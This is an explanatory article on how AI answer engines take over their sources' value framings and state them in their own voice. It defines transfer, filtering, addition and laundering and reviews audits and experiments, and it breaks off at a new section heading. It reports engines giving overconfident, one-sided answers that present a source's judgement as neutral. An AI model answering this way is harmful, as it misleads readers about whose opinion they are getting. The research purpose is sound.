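# How AI answer engines take over their sources' value judgements and present them as neutral

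## What is an answer engine, and what is a value framing?

An answer engine is a system that searches for documents and writes a single answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages it found. Examples include Perplexity, ChatGPT with search, and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results for some searches. The pages these systems draw on contain facts but also judgements, for example that a law is unfair, that one vacuum cleaner is the best for pet hair, or that a treatment is not worth the money. If the answer repeats a page's judgement, a reader may take it for a neutral finding.

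### From the query to the answer

Answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model (a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to produce more of it) can answer a question from its training alone, but in RAG the system first looks up documents and puts text from them into the model's prompt, the input the model works from.

An answer engine may not search for the user's words alone. Google's guide for website owners describes a step called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, has described the same mechanism, in which the system retrieves results for each smaller query and then combines them. In the guide's example, a user asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the model might generate searches for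 "best herbicides for lawns", chemical-free weeding and weed prevention. This example already involves judgements, because "fix" implies that weeds are a problem, and someone who likes clover would disagree. One of the generated searches also looks for pages that rank weedkillers, although the user typed neither "best" nor "herbicides".

The engine next retrieves and ranks pages. Google's AI features do this with the company's ordinary ranking systems, which fetch pages from its index, the stored catalogue of the web. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and could show it with a text snippet in an ordinary search. So whatever helps a page rank higher in ordinary search results is likely to help it here too.

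The system then has to find the useful passages. Google says its systems review specific information from the retrieved pages and can pick out the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. This is convenient for the reader, but it can separate a passage from its context. The system may take a paragraph from the middle of a newspaper column without the word "Opinion" at the top or the line at the bottom that names the author's employer.

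*Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a study of answer engines from the user's side, describes most clearly what happens after retrieval. The system composes a prompt that contains the query and the retrieved sources, and instructs the model to write a long, self-contained answer based on them. Inside the prompt, a campaign group's opinion and a table of official statistics are both text. A designer can label each passage with its publisher, or instruct the model to say whose opinion it is repeating, but the technique doesn't require either.

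The model then writes new sentences, and it can draw on what it learned in training as well as the retrieved text. Venkit and colleagues cite earlier research that had limited success in making models keep to the documents in the prompt. A phrase in the answer may therefore come from a source or from the model.

The links come last. In the simplest design, each link leads to a page that supports the statement beside it. Google's arrangement seems looser. According to *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of Google's guide, the company's models search for more supporting pages while producing the response. If so, a link may lead to a page that agrees with a sentence but was not its source.

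Like an answer engine, an ordinary page of search results selects and ranks sources, so it was never neutral. But it shows each result under the name of its own site, next to others that may disagree, and leaves the user to combine them. An answer engine combines the sources itself and presents the result in one voice.

Venkit and colleagues asked 21 people with technical expertise, mostly researchers and industry specialists, to run queries through both Google Search and one of three answer engines (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity) and to think aloud as they read. Sixteen complained that the engines used overconfident language, even for matters of opinion, and one participant called it the "God Voice". Nineteen complained that answers to debate questions gave only one side, and one of them remarked that the answer had conformed to the question although the cited sources discussed both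 negatives and positives. These figures count participants who complained, so they don't measure how often answers were overconfident or one-sided. The debate questions were also lopsided by design ("Why should zoos not exist?"), and the models behind such products have changed a great deal since. Still, as the remark about the sources illustrates, an answer engine can find a balanced set of pages and present only one side of what they say, which a list of links cannot do.

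### How widely people use them

Google Search has by far the largest answer engine. Its AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion users, according to a company figure that Fortune (2026) reported in May. AI Mode, Google's more conversational form of search, has over 1 billion monthly users, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google has since combined the two into one search experience. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reported from the company's autumn results that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. Longer questions have more room for the asker's own assumptions.

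In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week. Many people who read these answers presumably set out to do an ordinary search. Google shows an AI overview only when its systems judge that it adds something to the ordinary results, and often shows none. Users cannot switch the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. They can only choose a "Web" filter after each search, which leaves the plain links.

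Far fewer people go to a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% do so weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. Google restricts AI Overviews for breaking news, though it shows them for background questions about the same events. The restriction makes sense for accuracy, since early reports are often wrong. It does less to limit value judgements, because background answers tend to be the ones that explain who is to blame.

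### What framing is

The standard definition of framing comes from the study of journalism. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the matter. Information is salient if the audience finds it noticeable, meaningful or memorable. That view can be a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation or a recommended remedy, and a frame need not include all four. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned those rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

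A statement can be true and still frame an issue. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under it. Both descriptions are correct. For the same reason, Entman argued, reporters can follow every rule of objective journalism and still pass on a dominant frame, even if they scatter a few opposing facts through the story.

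He also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the audience, because readers bring their own ideas to it. This applies equally to answer engines, so finding a slant in an answer does not show that it has influenced readers.

A value framing is one that implies a judgement about what is good, bad, fair, harmful or worth having. Not every framing does. An answer that explains a power cut by the storm, and leaves out the forty-year-old transformer, has framed the cause without passing judgement on anyone (though the grid company will be pleased). Where a text does carry a value, it can do so in four ways:

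- **Explicit verdicts** state the judgement outright: "the best", "unfair", "a failure". They are the easiest to spot.
- **Loaded terms** describe and judge in one word. "Regime" and "government" can refer to the same people. Swapping in a blander word is not always free, either: Entman notes that once a term such as "affirmative action" has become standard, a writer who avoids it may lose credibility or baffle the audience.
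- **Presuppositions** are what a sentence takes for granted. "The council finally acted" asserts that the council acted, and assumes that it should have done so sooner.
- **The choice of what to mention** can favour one side through sentences that are all accurate. An answer may list a policy's benefits and never get to its costs.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC News articles by people and by language models. For one article, the human summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. The model's summary said that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". Since meat products generally contain animals, this tells readers almost nothing about what was found. The model's summary also leaves out the study, but it clearly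 conveys a judgement with the words "growing scandal".

But comparing the two summaries doesn't show whether the BBC's own article used the word "scandal". The model either repeated a judgement from the article or made one up. These are different findings about what answer engines do to their sources, so they need different names.

### Transfer, filtering, addition and laundering

Transfer means that the answer keeps a source's framing. Filtering means that the answer weakens or removes that framing. Addition means that the answer contains a framing found in none of its sources, which may come from the model's training, the designer's instructions or the way the user phrased the question. One answer can combine these, for instance by keeping one side's vocabulary while toning down the other's. Telling them apart requires reading the sources as well as the answer.

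Laundering is a special case of transfer, and it has three conditions:

1. The judgement comes from a source.
2. The answer states it in the engine's own voice, meaning that the sentence does not say who holds it.
3. The reader cannot easily trace whose judgement it is.

If the first condition fails, the engine has added the framing itself, though the reader will see no difference. If the second fails, the engine has reported somebody's opinion, which is normal. The third is a matter of degree. A link that displays a lobby group's name beside the sentence tells the reader a good deal about whose judgement it is. A small numeral at the end of a paragraph drawn from several pages tells the reader very little, and the reader has to open the page, find the passage and work out who is speaking. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only a third of people who see AI search answers said they consistently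 click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Google is still changing how its AI answers display links, and *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced the latest updates in May, so how easily a reader can trace a judgement also changes over time.

The metaphor comes from money, and it suggests that someone is to blame. But the three conditions don't require intent, so an engine can meet them without anyone having planned it. Whether the word is fair depends partly on whether a neutral answer was ever available, which is a separate dispute.

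### An invented example: rent control

Suppose that a city passes a law on rents, and someone asks an answer engine about it. The city, the law and the pages here are all invented. The engine retrieves three pages:

- A tenants' union writes: "The law is a long-overdue protection for everyone who rents."
- A landlords' association writes: "The law is an attack on small owners and will leave fewer flats to let."
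- A newspaper reports that the council passed the law by nine votes to six, and that it caps rent increases at 3% a year.

An answer engine could write "The tenants' union calls the law a long-overdue protection" or "The law is a long-overdue protection." It could put the same numbered link to the union's page after either sentence.

Both citations are accurate. The page linked in the first answer shows the union calling the law a "long-overdue protection", as the answer reports, and the page linked in the second uses the same phrase to describe the law. A test of claim fidelity, which checks whether the cited page supports the sentence, could pass both.

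Yet the two sentences make different claims. The first reports the union's opinion, and the union's page is enough to confirm it. The second is true only if the city had needed such a law for some time and the law does protect people. The union's page cannot establish that, because it shows only what the union thinks, and the union is a party to the dispute. Deleting "the tenants' union calls" and inserting "is" turns a report of a judgement into a judgement. If the reader also cannot easily see whose page the citation number refers to, all three conditions for laundering hold.

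Other sentences that the engine might write about the same law fall out as follows.

| Sentence in the answer | Origin of the judgement | What the engine has done |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenants' union calls the law a long-overdue protection." | The union's page | Transfer, with attribution |
| "The law is a long-overdue protection." | The union's page | Transfer, and laundering if the reader cannot easily trace it |
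| "The law is an attack on small owners." | The landlords' page | The same, in the landlords' favour |
| "The law caps rent increases at 3% a year." | None expressed | Filtering of both sides' verdicts |
| "The law is a sensible compromise." | None of the three pages | Addition |

The phrase "a sensible compromise" in the last row is a value judgement, though it may well sound more neutral than anything the union or the landlords wrote. It is also the only judgement in the table that nobody in the city has publicly endorsed.

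If an answer quotes the union by name but never mentions the landlords, readers learn whose judgement it is but not that anyone disputes it. A harder case is an answer that takes only facts from the union's page, such as how many households the cap covers and how much a typical tenant will save, and leaves out the warning about fewer flats. The union's framing has transferred through the selection of facts, so there is no single sentence to which the engine could have attached the union's name, and the second condition can't be applied. A definition broad enough to include this case would also include nearly every short answer. It seems better to call this case transfer and keep "laundering" for judgements that the answer puts into words, although the narrower term then misses a kind of slant that is hard for readers to notice.

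## Which sources do answer engines choose?

An answer can take on an outlook when the engine retrieves its sources, before the model writes anything. If an engine is asked about the invented rent law and retrieves only the tenants' union's page, its answer will leave out the landlords' view, even if it carefully attributes its claims.

The choice of pages is also the easiest stage for outsiders to measure, because answer engines display links that anyone can count. Researchers audit a working system by sending it many queries and analysing the responses, without access to its internals. They mostly count web domains, such as reuters.com, and look them up in databases that rate each site's credibility or political lean.

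### What research on ordinary search had shown

Answer engines find their pages by searching, so they may favour the same sources as ordinary search engines. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) summarises earlier audits of search engines, which found that news results came mostly from a small number of popular outlets, whoever was searching. Low-credibility sites were rare, and Google tended to show more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. It is hard to tell how much of that lean comes from the ranking. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters class many widely trusted American outlets as left-leaning, so a search engine that simply favoured trusted outlets would produce the same pattern.

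On some topics there are few outlets to choose from. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd called these data voids, searches for which few good pages exist, so that whoever has written about the subject supplies the results. Breaking news can create one, because people start searching before reporters have had time to write, and somebody with an interest in a term can also fill the void on purpose. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the day of a boxing match, when people were searching for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" before the fight had taken place. Google's AI Overview declared Jake Paul the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won. A list of links would at least have shown which account made the claim.

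The wording of a query also affects which outlets appear. For *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, Poudel and Weninger (2026) took 57 debate topics from ProCon.org, a non-partisan site about contested issues. They searched for each topic on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News in three versions: unchanged, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. They then checked the outlets' ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources for political bias and factual reliability. Adding "Trump" brought up more left-leaning outlets on all three engines. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be trying to balance the query, or that left-leaning outlets write a lot about Trump because they oppose him. If the second explanation is right, the engines may only be matching the name.

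Queries with a politician's name also returned somewhat less factual outlets than neutral queries did, and more headlines about conflict and political tactics. The headline finding is less certain, because a language model labelled the headlines and human coders often disagreed about the same ones. These findings concern words that users type, but an answer engine that turns a question into several searches adds its own words, which could affect the results of searches the user never sees in the same way.

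### Two studies of Google that seem to disagree

Two large studies from 2026 differ widely on how often Google shows AI Overviews and how good their sources are. Grossman and colleagues assembled 11,500 queries, including 5,000 real searches, product searches, debate questions and questions from Reddit. They added separate sets of trending searches and of questions about American politicians. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 55,393 queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches over 40 days.

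| | Grossman and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of queries | 11,500, of which 5,000 are a sample of real searches | 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sport |
| Date | December 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Searches with an AI Overview | 51.5% of the real searches | 13.7% |
| Political searches with an AI Overview | 93.8% of questions about politicians | 7.5% of trending political searches |
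| Credibility of cited sites, compared with ordinary results | Slightly lower: 11.4% questionable against 10.6%, on questions about politicians | Higher: an average of 0.732 against 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The difference in frequency comes largely from the queries. When Grossman and colleagues ran their own trending searches, they got AI Overviews for only 8.1%, below the other team's figure. Trending searches are often names or sports fixtures that people type while an event is under way, and Google is cautious about answering those. Xu and colleagues found overviews for 64.7% of the searches that began with a question word and for 9.5% of the rest. The results for politicians also fit this pattern. Every query about a politician had the form "What is the politician [name] known for?", a question whose answer rarely changes from one day to the next.

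Someone who types a senator's name during a scandal will probably get links, while someone who asks a question about the senator will probably get an overview. Searches starting with "why" produced an overview 73.4% of the time. People who ask "why" want a cause, and often someone to blame, so overviews probably answer political questions of this kind more often than the low average for political searches suggests.

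The two studies disagree about credibility, but they measured it differently. Grossman and colleagues calculated the share of sources that MBFC rates as medium or low in credibility. MBFC had rated only about half of the sources, so the gap of 0.8 percentage points could easily change direction if the rest had ratings. Xu and colleagues used a score that combines several expert and crowd ratings, on which Reuters gets 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. They compared average scores, which can rise without any change in the share of poorly rated sites.

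The two teams also meant different things by "ordinary results". Grossman and colleagues used about nine results per search. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search. Half of those links led to social media and other sites full of users' own posts, compared with only 14% of the overviews' citations. When Xu's team compared the overviews with only the first ordinary link, the link scored higher for credibility (0.777 to 0.740). With the first five links, the difference almost disappeared (0.740 to 0.734), and with the first ten, the overviews scored higher.

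In their most similar comparisons, both studies found that the top few links were about as credible as the overview's sources, or slightly more credible. Many of the links at the bottom of the page were to Facebook.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same set of roughly 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, eventually covering 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did, as well as fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because Aral and colleagues used MBFC's broad categories, which group unlike sites together. But when Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with MBFC's factuality ratings, the overviews' sources still scored higher than those on the full first page. The rating system therefore can't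 fully explain the difference, and the choice of queries and the number of links compared seem likelier causes. Ratings do have some effect, since Xu and colleagues found no significant difference on a measure that estimates a site's reliability from the links between news sites.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rated the pages themselves, ignoring the outlets' reputations. For 3,103 medical questions, it used checklists that cover, for example, whether a page names its author, gives a date and discloses who is behind it. Ordinary results scored slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six measures, including disclosure. Disclosure is probably the most important measure for value judgements, because readers need to know who owns and funds a page to tell whose opinion it contains.

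It is also unclear whether AI Overviews draw on a narrower or wider range of sites than ordinary search, because the studies disagree. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary search to the thousand most visited websites. Grossman and colleagues found that they linked less often to the thousand most popular sites, especially in first place, where these sites supplied 40.0% of the overviews' sources and 52.7% of ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues found that the five most cited sites took 20% of the overviews' citations but 47% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. That first page again includes the many links to social platforms, which would make it look concentrated.

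Studies agree more closely that the overview draws on different pages from those linked beneath it. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the sources returned for a query by either the overview or ordinary search appeared in both. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview were missing from the first page of results. Readers who scroll down to see what the overview is based on will often find other pages instead.

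A credible source also doesn't help much if it doesn't contain the claim. Xu and colleagues found that better sources did not reliably support the claims better. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against the cited pages. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the cited pages conflicted. The true rate may be lower, because the team didn't collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

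As with any test of claim fidelity, an answer can pass this one even if it presents a source's value judgement as neutral. The test's rules for splitting an answer into claims make this more likely, because they required each claim to be about the world, not the source.

### Which news outlets they cite

Yang studied a wider range of answer engines, using data from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask two AI search systems the same question and pick the better answer. The data, from spring 2025, contain 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

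OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations on fewer outlets than Google's or Perplexity's did. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets accounted for 67.3% of news citations for OpenAI, 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity. All three companies' models mostly cited outlets that Yang classed as centrist (between 73% and 85% of news citations). Left-leaning outlets made up 14.5% for OpenAI, 23.6% for Perplexity and 26.3% for Google, while right-leaning outlets made up at most 1.2% for any of them. When both answers in a comparison cited news, users showed no measurable preference based on the outlets' political lean or quality, but they did prefer longer answers.

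In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), Minici, Consonni and colleagues seem at first to have found something different. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models with web search for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, and compared the outlets with those on Google News. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose outlets slightly further to the left.

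These results can both be correct. Yang measured where the cited outlets stand politically, and Minici and colleagues measured how far they stand from those on Google News. If Google News leans left, a selection to the right of it may still lean left. Any headline about an AI system's "bias" is similarly hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared the system with.

Minici and colleagues also found a narrower range of outlets. Google News showed about 20 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 11 for GPT-4o-Mini and 13 for Claude. Gemini showed 15, but that difference was not statistically significant. Claude gave more prominence than the others to the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Governments and campaign groups publish to persuade, and a reporter who covers a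 White House statement would normally ask somebody else about it. Citing these organisations directly takes readers to the original source but skips the journalist, and a left-right scale barely measures this kind of difference.

The team also told the models that the reader was, for instance, old or young, or on the left or the right. None of these descriptions significantly changed which outlets the models chose. This suggests the preferences came from the systems rather than from guesses about the user, at least in these models, which their makers have since replaced. The models were fetching lists of articles, so the study doesn't show what they would have cited in a written answer.

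### Neutral questions before elections

An undecided voter may search for "who should I vote for". Damião and colleagues studied which parties appear in the answers. Before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the American presidential election that November, they used automated browsers to enter neutral queries into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 American counties. They put longer questions of the same kind to two chatbots, Microsoft Copilot with web access and ChatGPT without it. They counted mentions of parties, politicians and issues but did not rate the outlets.

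In Europe, results from all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. On Google, its share of mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls. The press also gave the radical right a lot of attention, but its share on Google was still 17 points higher than in the media. In the United States, Google's results mentioned both parties about equally. For queries about issues, though, 83% of the issues in the results were ones that matter more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was 62%.

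The results for chatbots were milder and based on far less data (the paper reports 205 answers in one place and 174 in another). ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more often than polls would predict, but no more often than the media did. It had no web access, so its choice of sources can't explain this result. Copilot, the only answer engine in the study, gave answers on American issues that closely resembled the results of Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, as one would expect if an answer engine inherits its selection of sources from the search engine behind it. Both chatbots mentioned Green parties more often than polls or media coverage would predict.

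Damião and colleagues did not measure the tone of the mentions, and they acknowledge that many may be negative or come from left-leaning outlets. They cite research on voting to argue that visibility helps parties anyway, and they may be right. But their result shows only how often a party appears, not whether the answers or search results recommended it.

### The language of the question

There is little evidence on whether changing the language of a question changes an engine's sources, and perhaps the outlook that comes with them. It should if the engine searches in that language, but some of the evidence points the other way. Yang describes a study by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai, who asked Copilot the same questions in five languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. In every language, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States. A voter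 in Taipei who asked in Chinese could therefore get an account based mainly on British and American sources. The fact that these outlets are foreign probably matters more here than whether they lean left or right at home.

Even in the same language, one engine can concentrate its references on a few sites much more than another does. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews from Google and the Chinese search company Baidu. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of references and approaches 1 if a single site gets them all. For Chinese queries, the coefficient was 0.895 on Baidu and 0.500 on Google. Baidu's most cited site received 27.1% of all references, compared with 6.6% for Google's, and Baidu owned most of the sites it cited most often.

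Other companies favour their own sites, though less strikingly. Poudel and Weninger found that Microsoft's Bing News ranked MSN, which Microsoft also owns, far higher than Google News did. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google pages more often than Google's ordinary results did.

### Paywalls, blocks, licences and product changes

An engine can only use pages it can reach, and many page owners want to be paid. Among the pages cited in AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found only 262 with a paywall, fewer than 1%, while at least half carried display advertising. Campaign groups and companies usually publish for free because they want people to read them. Paywalls therefore probably shift the mix of sources towards writers who have something to sell or promote, although nobody in these studies tested this.

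Publishers can also tell an AI company's crawler, the program that fetches pages, not to fetch theirs. Google offers a setting called Google-Extended for sites that don't want it to train future Gemini models on their pages or use the pages as sources for Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues listed 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, and found that all of them used this setting. So the setting works, but it also removes some of the most careful reporting on the web from Gemini's answers.

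The block should make no difference to AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of ordinary search. Yet the overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, even after Grossman and colleagues accounted for each site's popularity and subject. The cause is unclear, but sites that block crawlers may differ from other sites in ways the analysis didn't capture. At the time of both studies, publishers who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews altogether had to use controls that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search.

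A licensing deal doesn't guarantee that an answer engine will cite a site either. The discussion site Reddit has deals with both OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million, but its share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell sharply last August. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes the fall using figures from the analytics company Promptwatch. From 18 July to 7 August, Reddit supplied a steady 3.83% of the citations, among the largest shares of any site. On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. It averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a drop of 86%. OpenAI has not explained the drop, and nobody outside the company knows the cause for certain.

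Something similar had happened in September 2025, when Reddit's share fell from about 10% to about 2%. One popular explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time, which left them with the top 10 or 20. Another analytics company, Semrush, thought this change was too small to explain the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI might have rebalanced its sources on purpose. If the popular explanation is even partly correct, a technical setting at Google affected how often OpenAI's chatbot cited Reddit.

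Klonick and DiResta call this "invisible source skew", meaning that routine decisions inside AI companies gradually change what the public reads, without anyone announcing it or intending to mislead. Another of their examples is Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that other systems kept citing after its updates had stopped. The Reddit episode matters for value judgements because so much of Reddit consists of them, such as complaints that a dishwasher was a waste of money. If ChatGPT stops retrieving those posts, it has to base its verdict on the dishwasher on another source, perhaps a magazine or the manufacturer. The published figures don't show which sites took Reddit's place, so the effect on the verdicts is unknown. Citations may also understate Reddit's influence, since a model trained on Reddit posts can repeat their opinions without retrieving or citing them.

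### Does an outlet's lean become the answer's lean?

Most of these audits didn't measure the politics of the answers, so they can't show that an engine which cites left-leaning outlets gives left-leaning answers. There are also good reasons to doubt that citing such outlets automatically slants the answers the same way.

The ratings of outlets' political leanings are rough. Yang used a measure that classes an outlet as left-leaning if the people who share its links on Twitter are mostly registered Democrats. By this measure, *The Guardian* is centrist, while Sina, a Chinese web portal, and RBC, a Russian business news site, are left-leaning. That may accurately describe the Americans who share links to Sina, but it is very weak evidence about the page an answer engine found there. Even a sensible rating covers a whole outlet, and a newspaper's site includes court reports, opinion columns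 and recipes.

Many sources have no rating. Yang's analysis of political lean covers news outlets, which received 9% of the citations. The credibility scores that Xu and colleagues used covered 60.4% of the overviews' citations, and the missing sites were mainly social platforms and brands' own sites. Ratings are therefore most often missing for the pages with the most obvious stake in the subject. In the rent example, a database of news outlets would probably include the newspaper but omit both the tenants' union and the landlords' association.

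If left-leaning papers publish many hostile articles about the radical right, a page of search results full of those articles will count as left-leaning to a researcher who rates outlets, but will seem to favour the radical right to one who counts how often it is mentioned. This may partly explain why audits of the same search engine have reached opposite conclusions about its politics.

Finally, when the model writes the answer, it can tone down the views it found or add new ones. Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed. Of the AI Overviews that appeared, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no. When the researchers put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also used Google search, only 5.6% of its answers did so. The two systems mostly cited different pages, so their sources may explain some of the gap. But sources alone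 probably don't explain why AI Overviews were six times as likely to open by taking a side. Google's instructions to each system, or the way it trained them, could easily cause such a difference.

Sources may still affect what an answer says. Grossman and colleagues also made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", and found that AI Overviews often responded with a different list of sources. The more the list changed, the more the wording of the answer changed (a correlation of 0.62). But the researchers compared words, not judgements, and two answers can share few words and still take the same side. The system may also have read the altered query differently and changed both the sources and the text for that reason. Testing whether an outlook passes from page to answer would require keeping the question the same, swapping the pages, and comparing the judgements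 in the answers.

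## Does the answer take over the framing of its sources?

Several teams have run experiments roughly like this, putting texts with a known slant into a language model's prompt and studying what the model writes. They mostly work in the laboratory, because outsiders can't control which pages a working answer engine retrieves. Audits of working engines tend to measure other things. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), for example, compares five systems and reports sharp differences in how they word their answers and how selectively they use the pages they cite, but it does not directly measure ideological skew.

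The experiments leave little doubt that retrieved text can change which side a model takes. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary answers, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Answers from articles about COVID-19

For *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 published between 2020 and 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin. The rest followed international health and science standards.

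The team identified the outlooks in these articles from patterns of words. First they picked out words that were unusually common in one group of articles compared with the other. Next they looked for pairs of words that often appeared within four words of each other, and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to group the pairs that tended to occur in the same articles. Finally, an expert read the articles in which each pattern was strongest and described the outlook they seemed to share.

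This produced five "dimensions", of which the team used three. The two poles of each dimension are not opposite opinions. In the first, articles at one pole promote hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs, while articles at the other are about the pandemic's effects on mental health. Words typical of one pole are usually missing from the other, as one would expect of articles about different subjects.

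The team then questioned four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Qwen2.5), with and without retrieval. For each question, the retriever searched only articles at the matching pole. The ordinary prompt told the model to use "only the external knowledge present in the retrieved context" and to ignore its prior knowledge.

To score the results, the team combined each model's answers for one pole into a single text and converted it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They did the same with the pole's articles. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), which is 1 if both point in the same direction. The averages for the four models were as follows.

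| What the articles at this pole do | Similarity without retrieval | Similarity with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Promote disputed drugs | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Examine mental health in the pandemic | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Follow research ethics standards | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Compare treatments and conclude that questionable drugs work | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Use seemingly rigorous statistics to support disputed drugs | 0.80 | 0.88 |
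| Encourage the sharing and discussion of data | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Salari and colleagues conclude that the answers align with the ideology of the retrieved texts. Retrieval did make most of the answers more similar to the articles, but this may have little to do with ideology. Similarity rose more for the articles on mental health than for those promoting disputed drugs, although few people dispute that the pandemic affected mental health. A model given articles about anxiety and depression will write about those topics, which makes its answer resemble the articles.

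An answer can also resemble a text that it rejects. In the invented dispute over rents, the sentence "The law is not an attack on small owners" contradicts the landlords' complaint but shares nearly all its words, so the cosine similarity between the two would probably be high.

The team also tried a second prompt that described a pole's outlook and told the model to reflect it. In one example without retrieval, Gemini wrote with the ordinary prompt that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin was not an effective treatment, and with the second that the combination had shown promise. The second answer reads as closer to the articles promoting disputed drugs. Yet across all Gemini's answers without retrieval, similarity to those articles fell from 0.81 with the ordinary prompt to 0.75 with the second. These two answers may not be typical, but a good measure of ideology shouldn't fall when a model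 is told to adopt that ideology.

The models were also told to use only the retrieved text. If all of that text comes from one side, a model that follows the instruction can't mention the clinical trials that contradict it, so the experiment partly measures how well models follow instructions. An answer engine with the same instruction would have the same weakness, but one that let the model draw on its training might not.

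The paper is also inconsistent about which results are statistically significant. The text says that retrieval with the ordinary prompt made a significant difference to similarity in vocabulary, which the team measured separately, but not to similarity in meaning. The table reports the opposite. It marks the vocabulary result as not significant, although the p-value of 0.043 is below its threshold of 0.05. The models are also several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

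*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested the same four model families at five temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Retrieval increased similarity to the articles at all five, so the earlier result doesn't depend on one setting. Similarity was generally lowest at the lowest temperature.

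In another test, the team told GPT-4o-mini to remain strictly neutral, although the prompt contained slanted texts. Its answers became less similar to the texts, most of all in vocabulary and least in meaning. Perhaps the model replaced the articles' loaded terms with blander ones but still largely followed their choice of what to mention. But the team acknowledge that their similarity scores may not adequately measure ideology, and that people may need to judge the answers.

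### Changing the arguments and keeping the question

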